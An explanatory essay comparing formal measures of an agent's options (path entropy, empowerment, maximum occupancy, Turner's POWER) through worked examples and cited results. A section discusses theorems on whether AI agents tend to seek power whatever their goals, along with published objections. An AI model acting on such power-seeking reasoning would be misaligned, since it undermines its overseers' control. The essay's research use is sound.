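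Tiomkin and colleagues tested the weak case with an agent that could apply a torque of at most 1 newton metre to a pendulum and looked half a second ahead. At each step it chose the action that led to the most empowerment. It swung the pendulum back and forth for about 13 seconds until it reached the top, then held it there with very small torques. Using the same rule, the agent also raised and balanced a double pendulum with a motor only at the middle joint. It was given the equations of motion but no reward for being upright.

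The formula describes small variations around doing nothing, which is a poor approximation for a robot that has to make large movements. In *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control*, Chung, Shah and colleagues (2026) instead calculate the capacity around a planned sequence of actions and adjust the plan to increase it. With this method, a simulated one-legged hopper that had fallen over got up and settled into a stable crouch, while the standard method failed. Crouching gave the hopper more control than standing straight, which surprised the researchers and would probably have been missed by a designer who wrote a reward for standing up.

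### Endpoints, paths and feedback

The 2005 definition uses only the final reading and a sequence of actions fixed in advance. Later versions relax one or both of these restrictions.

A whole-path version measures how much the actions determine the full sequence of states. From the lobby, two-step empowerment over the whole path is 1.322 bits instead of 1, since the passenger also has some control over which upper floor the lift visits. On the grid, all 25 two-step sequences produce different paths, so the figure rises from 3.70 to 4.64 bits. Measuring the whole path isn't always an improvement. With five steps, each of the 3,125 sequences produces a different path whether or not a pushable box is nearby, so the score is 11.61 bits everywhere and no longer shows the advantage of being near the box. Salge and colleagues warn of the same problem for an agent that can sense all its past actions.

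The other change lets the agent use feedback. In the original, open-loop version, the agent can't adjust its later actions to what has happened, so the measure can miss control that the agent would have if it could observe the outcomes of chance events. In the closed-loop version, each action can depend on everything that has happened so far, but ordinary mutual information then overstates the agent's control. It came to 1 bit for the passenger who chose between L and B according to where the worn button had taken the lift, but only because the choice of second button copied the result of a chance event.

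Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a quantity called directed information, which the information theorist James Massey introduced in 1990, to avoid this. It is

I(A → path) = Σ I(A1, …, At; St | S0, …, St−1),

where the sum is over the time steps t. Each term is the information that the actions so far give about the next state, beyond what the earlier states already give. For that passenger, every term is zero. Closed-loop empowerment is the largest directed information that any policy with access to the history can achieve.

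Ruiz-Serra and colleagues explain that this version is never smaller than the open-loop or endpoint versions. A policy can ignore observations, which makes it open-loop, and the endpoint is part of the path. In a fully observed decision process, this version also has the additivity that ordinary mutual information lacks, so one can calculate it backwards from the last step, as with path entropy. Each upper floor is worth 1 bit with one step to go, so the lobby with two steps to go is worth 0.322 + 1 = 1.322 bits.

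Another closed-loop definition treats whole policies, which Ji and colleagues call skills, as the inputs to the channel. The agent chooses a skill, follows it while reacting to what happens, and stops at a random time. A discount factor sets how long the agent usually continues. Empowerment is the largest possible mutual information between the skill and the state where the agent stops.

Each skill leads to some distribution over later states, and Ji and colleagues prove that empowerment is a distance between distributions. The agent's skills are compared with a single compromise distribution, chosen to make its largest distance from any distribution the agent can bring about as small as possible. Empowerment is that largest distance, measured in the same way as d in the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm. In the lift, the distributions for both buttons are 0.322 bits from the best compromise. Highly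 empowered states are central in the sense that the agent can reach very different futures from them.

Such a state need not be in the middle of the map. In one of their grid worlds, a key at the top of a hallway opens closed regions. The empowerment-maximising agent collects the key before going to the centre. Salge and colleagues had written in 2013 that nobody could say when empowerment reflects global properties such as centrality. The theorem partly answers that question for this kind of centrality.

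### Estimating empowerment at scale

None of these calculations is practical when an agent has thousands of possible observations and no exact model of its world. Recent methods train a neural network to make predictions instead. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* describes the simplest version, in which the network predicts which action the agent took from the states before and after it. If the predictions are much better than they could be from knowing only how the agent usually chooses actions, the action must have had a recognisable effect on the resulting state. The average improvement, measured in log probability, is a lower bound on the mutual information and therefore on empowerment.

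In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to skills by training two policies together. The first travels to a state, and the second then carries out a randomly chosen skill from there. A classifier predicts which skill was used from the state where it began and a state reached later. The second policy is rewarded for making its skills easy to identify. The first is rewarded for reaching states from which skills are easy to identify, since this identifiability is an estimate of a state's empowerment.

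In Craftax-Classic, a fast version of the survival game Crafter, players collect materials, make tools and fight enemies. After a billion steps of training without any reward from the game, an agent using the method unlocked 7 to 8 of the 22 achievements per episode. The best earlier result for an agent with only intrinsic rewards was about 5.5. The agent gathered wood and saplings, made tools, fought zombies and, early in training, built shelters out of plants and crafting tables. A comparison agent rewarded only for surviving learned to survive but didn't learn the more complex crafting.

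In a simulated arena with a four-legged "ant" and a ball, the ant's behaviour depended on which variables the measure covered. When it covered all 42 variables describing the ant and the ball, the ant went to the middle of the arena, away from the walls. The ant went to the ball when the measure covered only the ball's position, and then used its skills to kick the ball in different directions. In a third environment, a robot gripper moved close to a set of cubes and stayed there until it used its skills to knock them about. Two earlier methods for estimating empowerment did not reliably produce these behaviours.

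These results show that agents can pursue empowerment in large environments, but the researchers had to make important choices. In Craftax-Classic, they measured control over the agent's inventory and left out health and hunger, because an agent with fine control over its health would have skills for harming itself. In the continuous environments, they trained the classifier on a slightly different quantity, because the exact one made it rely on tiny differences. The scores there are thus looser estimates of empowerment than the theory suggests.

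### The strongest case for empowerment

Empowerment measures only the variety in future states that an agent can produce on purpose. Tiomkin and colleagues contrast it with the entropy of a drifting system, which can reach many states without the agent controlling which one. A boat without a rudder, for example, has no options by this standard, even if it could drift into many harbours. This is close to what people ordinarily mean by having options.

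Empowerment can be calculated from just the transition probabilities, the actions and sensors, and a horizon. Like path entropy, it needs no goals or rewards, but it also needs no assumption about how the agent or the system will usually move, because taking the maximum removes any dependence on that.

Empowerment also does not depend on how many names the modeller gives to the same action. The ten buttons that do nothing made the basement attractive under the maximum occupancy principle, but they leave its endpoint empowerment at zero. An agent that maximises empowerment therefore has a reason to avoid death even if the modeller's list of actions includes some that a dead agent could still "take".

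Ji and colleagues prove in *The Geometry of Empowerment* that empowerment has some value for an agent whose goal is still unknown. They consider a world with finitely many states, each with a random reward drawn from the same normal distribution with mean zero. The agent learns the rewards, then picks the best of the skills it already has. If the variance equals the number of states, its expected reward is at least about half the mutual information between skills and outcomes, in nats. A more empowered state can still be worse. In one of their examples, a state with two clearly separate outcomes has more empowerment than a state with three that overlap, but a lower expected reward. The guarantee also relies on treating all states alike, and Ji and colleagues prove that empowerment can be arbitrarily large but almost useless when the rewards depend on things the agent can't control.

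## Measuring options by average best value over many goals

People keep corkscrews because they may later have a goal that a corkscrew would help with. Average optimal value scores positions on the same principle. It measures how well an agent could do at each goal from a given position, averaged over randomly drawn goals.

Turner and colleagues built their definition of power on this average. To examine the claim that highly intelligent agents would tend to seek power whatever their goals, they needed a definition that didn't depend on one particular goal. They adopted the dispositional view from philosophy that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Money gives people power in this sense because it helps with so many things, while a person in handcuffs has little power because they can't achieve most goals. How much something helps depends on the circumstances. *Seeking Power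 is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a post introducing the theory, gives the example of someone living alone near Alpha Centauri, who would have little use for banknotes.

### From optimal value to POWER

Write V*_R(s, γ) for the optimal value of state s when the agent's goal is the reward function R and its discount factor is γ. If D is a distribution over reward functions, the average optimal value of s is

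V*_D(s, γ) = E[V*_R(s, γ)], with R drawn from D.

Options are valuable because the agent knows its goal before it acts, so it can follow a different policy for each R. If it had to commit to one policy before learning the goal, and every state had the same average reward, all policies would do equally well and extra options would add no value.

Turner and colleagues found two faults in this average as a measure of power. It includes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer do anything about, and it usually grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Their corrected measure, which they write in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word, is

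POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)].

Subtracting R(s) removes the present reward. The later rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ gives a weighted average of those rewards. For example, suppose an agent is stuck forever in a state whose reward is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The agent has no other options whatever γ is, but its average optimal value is 5 when γ = 0.9 and 50 when γ = 0.99. Its POWER is 0.5 for both values of γ.

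### The best of k draws

The simplest case with a real choice is an agent that can move to any one of k end states and must then stay there. Give each end state an independent reward, uniform between 0 and 1. The best policy is to go to the end state with the highest reward, so the agent's POWER is the expected maximum of k draws. All k draws fall below x with probability x^k, so the expected maximum is

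∫ (1 − x^k) dx from 0 to 1 = 1 − 1/(k + 1) = k/(k + 1).

| End states | Average best reward | Empowerment in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 1.58 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 3.32 |
| 20 | 0.952 | 4.32 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 6.64 |

Going from one end state to two adds 0.167 to the average best reward, while going from 10 to 20 adds only 0.043. Empowerment, which is log2 k here, rises by one bit in both cases. The two measures rank the positions the same way but differ in how much a large set of options is worth compared with a small one.

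This is partly because the uniform distribution caps rewards at 1. Suppose instead that each end state has a 1% chance of satisfying the goal completely and otherwise doesn't satisfy it at all. The average best reward is then 1 − 0.99^k, and a second option almost doubles it, from 0.010 to 0.0199. With exponentially distributed rewards of mean 1, the expected maximum is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, which grows roughly like the logarithm of k, as empowerment does. Turner and colleagues allow only bounded rewards, which excludes the exponential distribution, but cutting it off at a very high reward would give nearly the same numbers.

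In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) conjectures a more general link between empowerment and POWER. In a deterministic world, an agent with E bits of empowerment at some time step can choose among 2^E states at that step. The conjecture is that when the world also has an absorbing state, the agent's POWER is at least as high as if it got the best of 2^E reward draws at that step and an average reward at every other step.

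The thesis also bounds POWER when rewards are independent and follow the same distribution. POWER is at least the mean reward, which is what an agent with only one possible future gets. It is at most the expected highest reward across all states, which an agent reaches only if it can go to any state in one step and stay there.

### Why more options give more POWER

Turner and colleagues use a small graph to explain their general result. A simplified version has two rooms and a shutdown state called Off. The left room contains states A and B, and the right room contains C and D. The agent can't move between the rooms. In the left room, it can stay in A indefinitely, but from B it must return immediately to A. In the right room, it can stay in either state or move between them. An agent in Off stays there.

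With independent uniform rewards and γ = 0.9, POWER is 0.5 in Off, 0.588 in A and 0.667 in C. From C, the agent can always settle in the better of two states. From A, it can't settle in B, so when B has the higher reward, the agent gets that reward only every other step.

To compare options in general, Turner and colleagues define an option as a list of how often a policy is expected to visit each state, with later visits discounted. From A, the agent can stay in A or alternate between A and B. From C, it can stay in C, alternate between C and D, or move to D and stay there. Relabeling the states by swapping A with C and B with D turns the two options from A into "stay in C" and "alternate between C and D", both available from C. The options from C therefore contain a copy of the options from A, plus one more, moving to D and staying there.

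This is enough to compare the two states without choosing a reward distribution:

1. Take any reward function under which A offers better future rewards than C.
2. Swap the rewards of A and C, and those of B and D.
3. C can now do at least as well as A could before, because it has a copy of each of A's options.
4. A can now do no better than C could before, because each of A's options is a copy of one that C had.
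5. C is therefore better than A under the swapped rewards.

Every reward function that favours A thus has a partner that favours C, and no two of them share a partner. Suppose one of the four states has a reward of 1, another has 0.9 and the other two have 0. With γ = 0.9, C does better in eight of the 12 ways to place these rewards, and A does better in four. A does better whenever its reward is 1, and also when B has 1 and A has 0.9.

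Turner and colleagues' full proposition applies to distributions of reward functions as well as to single ones. Suppose that swapping pairs of states turns every option of s' into an option of s, ignoring any option of s' that is never the single best one for any reward function, such as alternating between C and D. Then, for every discount factor and every bounded distribution, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards among the states give s more POWER than s' as give it less. If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, rearranging the rewards leaves the overall distribution unchanged, so s has at least as much POWER as s'.

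The proposition doesn't rank two states if each has an option with no copy in the other. To compare them, one has to calculate POWER for a particular distribution.

### What the assumptions are for

The definition assumes that the agent follows an optimal policy for whichever goal it has. This makes POWER a property of the position, since a clumsy agent and a skilful one get the same score there. The symmetry argument also depends on this assumption, because an extra option is only certain to do no harm if the agent chooses well.

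Measuring power by what an optimal policy could achieve can give strange results. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, yet it seems wrong to say that a person has the power to win the lottery. They illustrate the problem with an agent that has an astronomical number of actions. If it goes left, it can easily find two end states. If it goes right, two actions each lead to a different end state, and all the others lead to a third. When rewards are drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 and the agent cares about the distant future, the right side scores 3/4 and the left 2/3. But an agent that hasn't discovered the two rare actions can expect only 1/2 on the right.

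Turner and colleagues also define a version of POWER that uses the best policy the agent knows for each goal instead of the optimal one. Under this version, an agent can gain power by learning as well as by moving. The drawback is that the score no longer depends only on the agent's position, so anyone calculating it must also describe what the agent knows.

The theory also assumes a finite environment that the agent can observe fully. With finitely many states, there are finitely many ways to rearrange the rewards, so one can count how many favor each option. Full observation lets the agent choose actions based on its actual state. Calculating the score also requires knowing the transition probabilities. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that most real tasks are only partly observable and that learned policies are rarely optimal. They expect their main conclusions to carry over but haven't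 proved this. They also note that irregular randomness makes exact copies of options harder to find.

The choice of reward distribution matters most. Requiring the distribution to be bounded guarantees that the average exists, but still allows many different distributions. For example, if the distribution always puts the only reward in Off, then Off has the highest possible POWER, even though an agent there can do nothing.

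Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, proves that treating all outcomes alike does not settle the matter. An example with two boats and four harbours illustrates the proof. The skipper of the first boat can avoid any one harbour, but the boat then drifts into one of the other three at random. The skipper of the second can aim for any one harbour and reaches it half the time. Otherwise, the boat is equally likely to end up in each of the other three.

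| Value of the harbours to the skipper | Boat that can avoid one | Boat that can aim for one |
|---|---|---|
| Three worth 1, one worth 0 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| One worth 1, three worth 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Independent and uniform | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Tarsney calls agents like the skipper in the top row "easy to please" and those like the skipper in the middle row "hard to please". Every harbour is equally likely to be the exceptional one in both rows, yet the boats rank in opposite orders. Under the uniform distribution they tie. So no complete ranking of positions can predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose under every even-handed distribution of goals. Empowerment is 0.415 bits for the boat that can avoid a harbour and 0.208 bits for the other, so it ranks the first boat higher even when the skipper would be better off in the second.

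The "vote" does not require committing to one distribution, but it gives every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that this reveals little about how an actual agent will behave. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 could not easily have had those values the other way round. Adding more crimes to the list would create many more rearrangements that favour crime, but would hardly make the person more likely to commit one. Turner and colleagues accept that some rearrangements may be more likely than others. The objection is serious for predictions about what agents will do, but less so for POWER as a measure of options, since anyone with better information about an agent's likely goals can put it into the distribution.

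Reward functions here only represent goals. Turner later added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, in which he maintains that the paper's technical claims are correct but calls its picture of how rewards work in reinforcement learning badly unrealistic. That criticism is about how training shapes real systems, so it doesn't affect the calculations above.

### The strongest case for average best value

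Path entropy and empowerment are measured in bits, and it isn't obvious why an agent should want more bits. With average best value the reason is clear, because an option counts only to the extent that it lets the agent do better at some goal. This measure is in units of reward, so one can also compare an option's benefit with the reward given up to get it. With uniform rewards, a fourth end state adds 0.05 per step and a hundredth end state adds about 0.0001, so an agent that doesn't yet know its goal should give up very little to get the hundredth.

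The measure is also fairly easy to estimate by sampling reward functions, solving the decision process for each, and averaging the results. With rewards between 0 and 1, a bound in Turner's thesis implies that 738 samples are enough to get within 0.05 of the true POWER with 95% confidence, however many states there are. Solving a large process 738 times may still be slow.

Random transitions need no special treatment, because optimal value is already an expected value. In the lift example, suppose the floors have independent uniform rewards and the passenger cares only about the next step (the limit as γ approaches 0). Both buttons work on the upper floors, so an upper floor scores 2/3. In the lobby, button 1 gives the first floor's reward, while the worn button 2 gives, in expectation, the average of the two upper floors' rewards. The passenger presses 2 only when the second floor has the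 higher reward, so the lobby scores 7/12. Repairing the button would raise this to 2/3.

Having no choice scores 1/2. Measured from that baseline, the worn button, which works half the time, provides exactly half the benefit of a working one but only about a third of the empowerment. If button 1 were removed, the lift would still stop at either upper floor at random, but the lobby would score only 1/2, the same as the jammed basement.

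## Does uncontrollable randomness count as an option?

Path entropy gives the lobby with only the worn button a full bit for the next move, the most possible with two floors. Empowerment and average best value both score it no higher than the jammed basement. The three measures differ most in cases like this.

Rearranging the definition of mutual information shows where the disagreement comes from:

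H(S') = I(A;S') + H(S'|A).

The entropy of the outcome is the sum of a controlled part, which the agent's action determines, and an uncontrolled part, which remains uncertain once the action is known. An entropy over future states includes both parts, while empowerment is the largest value the controlled part can take.

### Four panels of levers

The following invented example separates the two parts. An operator stands at a panel of four levers and pulls one at random. There are four versions of the panel:

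- Working levers: each lever produces its own outcome every time.
- Unreliable levers: each lever produces its intended outcome with probability 0.7 and each of the other three outcomes with probability 0.1.
- Dice: whichever lever the operator pulls, one of 16 outcomes follows, all equally likely.
- Dead levers: the same single outcome follows every pull.

For the last column of the table, each outcome has an independent reward, uniform between 0 and 1, and the operator knows the rewards and chooses the best lever instead of pulling at random. The other columns are in bits.

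| Panel | Outcome entropy | Controlled part (capacity) | Uncontrolled part | Entropy of action and outcome together | Average best value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working levers | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.80 |
| Unreliable levers | 2 | 0.64 | 1.36 | 3.36 | 0.68 |
| Dice | 4 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 0.50 |
| Dead levers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.50 |

With the unreliable levers, all four outcomes are equally likely overall, so the outcome entropy is 2 bits. Once the lever is known, the remaining uncertainty is −0.7 log2 0.7 − 3 × 0.1 log2 0.1 = 1.36 bits, which leaves 0.64 bits under the operator's control. No other way of choosing levers gives the operator more control, because the levers are all alike. To get the most reward, the operator pulls the lever whose intended outcome is best. The best of four rewards averages 0.8 and the other three add up to 1.2 on average, so the expected reward is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.1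 × 1.2 = 0.68.

Outcome entropy is the closest match to causal path entropy, if the random pulls correspond to random jostling. The maximum occupancy principle adds up the joint entropy of action and outcome when it gives actions and transitions equal weight. Both entropies rank the dice first. Empowerment and average best value rank the working levers first and rank the dice equal to the dead levers.

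The combined entropy has three parts:

H(A,S') = I(A;S') + H(S'|A) + H(A|S').

The last term measures variation in the choice of lever that cannot be detected from the outcome. It accounts for all 2 bits of the dead levers' entropy and 2 of the dice's 6 bits. As a result, when working levers wear and become unreliable, the combined entropy rises from 2 bits to 3.36, even though the operator has less control over the outcome.

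Unreliability lowers the other two measures by different proportions. Unreliable levers keep only 32% of the capacity of working ones, but 60% of the gain in average optimal value over the 0.5 that an operator gets with no control. Both measures assign no value to noise itself, but they assign different values to partial control.

Some psychological evidence supports treating actions with random results like actions with no effect. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) cites Martin Seligman's idea of learned helplessness. Seligman argued that people learn to avoid situations in which their actions seem to have random results or none, and that being stuck in one can damage their mental health. The paper also cites experiments in which people doing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better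 when they had more of it. These findings are about what people like and how well they cope, so they support empowerment as an account of motivation more directly than as a definition of options.

### Kappen's objection to causal path entropy

Causal path entropy has a more basic problem. In *Comment*, a short reply to the paper on causal entropic forces, Kappen (2013) argued that the measure is a sum of local amounts of noise. If the noise is the same everywhere, so is the measure, and the force disappears.

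In one dimension, the argument begins with a system that moves in short steps:

x(t+1) = x(t) + f(x(t)) + noise.

The function f contains everything predictable, such as gravity or the pull of a spring. The noise follows a bell curve with variance ν. The derivation then goes as follows:

1. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The path entropy is therefore the sum of the entropies of the steps, each averaged over the places where the system might be at that time.
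2. From any given place, the next position follows a bell curve centred on x(t) + f(x(t)). The predictable forces move the centre of the curve but leave its shape unchanged.
3. The entropy of a bell curve depends only on its width. Here it is ½ ln(2πν) + ½.
4. If ν is the same everywhere, each step contributes the same amount wherever the system is. A path of T steps has T times that entropy, whatever its starting point.
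5. The causal entropic force is proportional to the gradient of this entropy. The gradient of a constant is zero, so there is no force.

The same argument works in any number of dimensions and for arbitrarily short steps. Kappen noted that the noise in all four systems simulated in 2013 doesn't depend on the state.

The invented particle described earlier moved away from the wall only because there was more noise on the open side, with eight ways to continue instead of two. Kappen's objection is that the simulated systems contain no such difference in noise.

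Wissner-Gross and Freer's walls are elastic, so they don't remove any futures. Kappen points out that a path that bounces off an elastic wall is the mirror image of one that would have gone straight on. Suppose a particle in a corridor takes ten steps, each left or right on a fair coin toss, and a step into the wall leaves it where it is. Each toss still has two different results beside the wall, so the path entropy is 10 bits there, the same as in the middle. A wall that absorbed the particle would remove futures, because paths would end there, and any force would then come entirely from the wall.

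In continuous time the entropy has no finite value, because the entropy of each step falls without limit as the steps get shorter. Kappen considers replacing the entropy with a relative entropy, which compares the system's paths with those of some reference system. The relative entropy does depend on the starting point and could produce a force, but Wissner-Gross and Freer don't specify a reference system. In any case, their derivation uses random pushes at separate moments, so the discrete-time version of the objection applies to it.

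Researchers working on the free energy principle, a theory of how living systems maintain themselves, reached the same result independently. According to *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022), random fluctuations are the only source of uncertainty about a path once its starting point is known, so their size determines the path entropy. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) repeats this and states the assumption that the fluctuations are the same size in every state.

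The force also vanishes in a deterministic world, so Kappen's result means that it requires noise that varies from place to place. A perfectly reliable machine with a thousand buttons would have a path entropy of zero unless something pressed the buttons at random.

### Noise as a stand-in for choice

The best defense of path entropy starts from that last condition. In the 2013 simulations, the random thermal pushes act only on the parts of the system that the entropic force also acts on. In the cart-and-pole system, for example, they push the cart, and the pole moves only because the cart does. The random pushes act where a motor would, so one can read them as a sample of everything the agent might choose to do.

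The pushes are then the action A in the identity. If nothing else is random, the uncontrolled part H(S'|A) is zero, and all the path entropy is information about what the agent did. On this reading, it also makes sense that the force vanishes in a deterministic world, since an agent whose pushes are fixed in advance has no choices. Wissner-Gross and Freer instead present the pole's swing as an effect of "potential future noise".

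Later users of the measure have moved towards this reading. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) models how animals in a group decide. It gives every available future path the same probability, so the entropy is the logarithm of the number of paths and does not depend on physical jostling. *Resilience as pathway diversity* (2019) applies causal entropy to a simple model of a poverty trap. It requires the modeller to specify what people in the system can do, such as steering away from a threshold. It uses the entropy only to describe how many pathways are open, and calls the claim that intelligent agents follow the entropic force controversial.

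The reply works only if the modeller confines the noise to the agent's own moving parts. The general definition of causal path entropy includes everything the environment might do, so a gusty wind on the pole would raise the score just as pushes on the cart do.

The reply also doesn't answer Kappen's derivation. If the same random pushes are available everywhere and every sequence of pushes produces a different path, the path entropy equals the entropy of the pushes, which is the same everywhere. Whole-path empowerment had this problem on the grid, where it was 11.61 bits with or without a box nearby. Giving all paths equal probability helps where some places offer more moves than others, but not where the same moves are always available. So the reply gives path entropy a sensible meaning but doesn't explain why the simulated cart raised its pole. Kappen concluded that the published definition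 cannot explain this, though he allowed an exception for systems with unobserved variables.

### Experiments with noisy surroundings

The maximum occupancy principle weights actions and noise separately, with β as the weight on noise. When β = 0, noise adds nothing directly to the score, but all four panels then score 2 bits because the operator can vary the choice of lever equally well at each.

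Besides the pet simulation, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested positive values of β in three simulations where part of the environment was noisy. In one, they made one room noisy in the four-room arena with food in the corners. Whatever the agent did in that room, it moved to a random neighbouring cell or stayed where it was, with equal probability. This is a spatial version of the "noisy TV" problem, in which an agent rewarded for unpredictable observations gets stuck in front of a screen showing static.

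One-step empowerment is zero throughout the noisy room because every action has the same effect. Away from the walls, however, the next cell is equally likely to be any of nine, so its entropy is ln 9, or 2.20. With β = 0.3, the attraction is an extra 0.66 for each step there, compared with an action entropy of at most 2.20 in any room.

Agents spent more time in the noisy room as β increased and less as the discount factor γ increased. An agent can't steer towards food in the noisy room, and one that looks far enough ahead takes into account the action and state entropy it will lose if it starves.

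In the cart-and-pole version, any force the agent applied on the right half of the track had no effect with probability η. The episode ended if the pole tilted more than 36 degrees or the cart reached the end of the track. The agent spent more time on the right as β increased, at every failure rate tested. For some combinations of β and η, this considerably shortened its episodes. With β = 0, the agent avoided the right half more as failures became more common.

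With β = 1, the time spent on the right was greatest at an intermediate failure rate. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this a form of stochastic resonance, the general name for effects that are strongest at moderate noise. The effect arises partly because a force that fails half the time produces 1 bit of uncertainty, while one that always fails or always works produces none.

The third simulation used the four-legged robot, with noise in half of its arena. At every step in that half, each of the 27 numbers describing the robot's body and motion shifted by a small percentage, up or down with equal probability. With shifts of 1%, agents with β = 0 had no clear preference between the halves, while those with a positive β preferred the noisy one. With shifts of 5% or 7%, agents with β at or near zero avoided the noisy half, because the noise could make them fall. Agents with larger values of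 β still preferred it, with little effect on how long they survived.

The size of the shifts had no effect on the reward for noise, because two equally likely results have the same entropy whether they differ by 1% or 7%. Larger shifts made the noisy half less attractive only because they made a fall more likely.

In general, occupancy-maximising agents avoid noise when it threatens to end their path, by hunger or a fall, and not because it takes away their control. Without such a threat, looking further ahead makes no difference. An operator who could stay at one panel forever would collect 6 bits per pull from the dice and 2 from the working levers, so with equal weights the dice would score higher at every discount factor. Similarly, nothing in the simulation could kill the agent that left a fence open for its pet. It would have received the same reward for freeing a large die that rolled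 around the arena at random.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues regard this flexibility as an advantage. They note that people also prefer noisy TVs under some conditions, and that a suitable β and γ can reproduce either the attraction or the avoidance. In a theory of behaviour this flexibility is a drawback, because the theory predicts neither until someone has fixed β on other grounds. Any positive β also makes the measure a faulty way to count options, because it gives credit for events the agent can't influence.

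More recent work has mostly set the issue aside. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, extend the principle to agents that can't see everything. Their agent lives on a grid of 25 cells with food sources in two opposite corners, and it can tell whether a source contains food only by going there. Its state includes its current beliefs about both sources. The theory allows any β. A positive value would also reward the agent for not knowing what its next observation will be, but Mylonas and Moreno-Bote set β to zero in their simulations for simplicity. Their agent moved back and forth between the two sources, while an empowerment-maximising agent mostly stayed near one, where it had more control.

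### A negative weight on noise

If a positive β rewards noise, a negative β should penalise it. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues suggest in passing that this could approximate empowerment while keeping the additivity that makes path entropy easy to calculate. The panels provide a test. With α = 1 and β = −1, the score for a single pull is

H(A) − H(S'|A).

The working levers score 2 bits and the unreliable ones 0.64, both equal to their capacities. But the dead levers also score 2 bits and the dice score −2, though both should score zero.

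This happens because mutual information is H(S') − H(S'|A), but the formula uses H(A) instead of H(S'). The substitution makes no difference when the two entropies are equal. H(A) is larger than H(S') with dead levers, because the operator's choices vary and the outcome doesn't. It is smaller with dice, where the outcome has 4 bits of entropy and the choice has only 2.

No other negative β solves the problem, because dead levers produce no noise to penalise and so tie with working levers at every value of β. To separate the two, a measure has to reflect whether different actions lead to different results, and neither entropy in this formula does.

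Because the dice score is negative, an operator who can never leave the dice panel has a value of −2/(1 − 0.9) = −20 bits when γ = 0.9. Death has a value of zero, so an agent given the choice would almost always prefer it. Under the original principle, agents tend to avoid death because no state can have a value below zero, which is true only if β is not negative. Kiefer also notes that negative weights can lead an agent to minimise entropy. The suggestion may still be useful in worlds where every action has a distinct effect and noise never exceeds the variety of actions, but empowerment and action entropy hardly differ in those worlds.

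### Randomness that an agent can correct

Empowerment can also err in the opposite direction, by counting real control as noise. Suppose a hallway light has a switch at each end, and flipping either one reverses the light. A neighbour tosses a coin to decide whether to leave the light on (B = 1) or off (B = 0). The agent then either flips its own switch (A = 1) or leaves it alone (A = 0). The light ends up on if exactly one of A and B is 1, which is written A XOR B.

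Suppose the agent has to decide whether to flip the switch before the neighbour tosses the coin. Either way, the light ends up on half the time. The agent's plan carries no information about the result, so open-loop empowerment over the final state is zero. If the agent looks at the light before deciding, it can always choose whether the light ends up on or off.

If the neighbour has already tossed the coin when the calculation begins, the state of the light is part of the starting state, and even open-loop empowerment is 1 bit. The coin toss itself is unchanged, but the agent can now see the result before it fixes its action.

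The version of closed-loop empowerment based on directed information gives the right answer. The agent has no influence on the neighbour's toss, so that step contributes zero. Once the agent can see the light, its choice of whether to flip the switch determines the final state, which contributes 1 bit. Average best value doesn't have this problem, because it assumes a policy that responds to the current state. With independent uniform rewards for "on" and "off", an agent that can see the light gets 2/3 on average, and one that can't gets 1/2.

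In control theory, Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* uses the same example, as a "controlled-NOT" gate. The controller can flip a bit or leave it alone, and its task is to make the bit's value more certain. If the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the controller can't do this without looking at it. Looking gives the controller 1 bit of information, which lets it remove 1 bit of uncertainty. The paper proves that, in general, feedback lets a controller remove at most one extra bit of uncertainty for each bit it observes. This result is about narrowing outcomes down, while empowerment is about choosing between them, but in both cases the agent's advantage comes from seeing the random event in time to act on it.

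The mistake can have large effects on behaviour. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016) describes a "dangerous grid world" in which a long blind sequence of moves from the centre is very likely to end in a reset. Open-loop empowerment at the centre therefore falls quickly as the sequences get longer, and the highest score is inside a corridor in one corner. With closed-loop policies, the score at the centre rises with length, and agents prefer to stay there. The paper concludes that open-loop policies are unsuitable for measuring empowerment as well as for acting on it.

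A more recent test is the "Windy Bridge" in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation* (Tiomkin, Salge and Polani, 2025). A bridge three cells long connects a small area on the left to a large open area on the right, and an agent that falls into the water on either side of the bridge dies. The wind sometimes replaces the agent's move with a random one. A sequence of moves fixed in advance will probably end in the water, so open-loop empowerment falls towards the middle of the bridge, and an agent that always moves to a higher score never crosses. When the calculation allows the agent to correct its course, the score rises steadily across the bridge and the agent crosses. Without wind the two scores are identical, and the gap between them widens as the wind gets stronger.

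But process empowerment brings the first mistake back. It is the largest mutual information between the final state and the whole history before it, which includes the states the agent observed as well as its actions, so it also counts the influence of noise. Tiomkin, Salge and Polani acknowledge this and explain how to exclude the observed states, but they keep them because a variant of the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm can then calculate the score.

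The hallway example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the agent's switch is disconnected, so the agent can only watch what the neighbour does.

| Measure | Working switch | Disconnected switch |
|---|---|---|
| Open-loop empowerment, final state | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Process empowerment | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Closed-loop empowerment from directed information | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Average best value | 0.67 | 0.50 |

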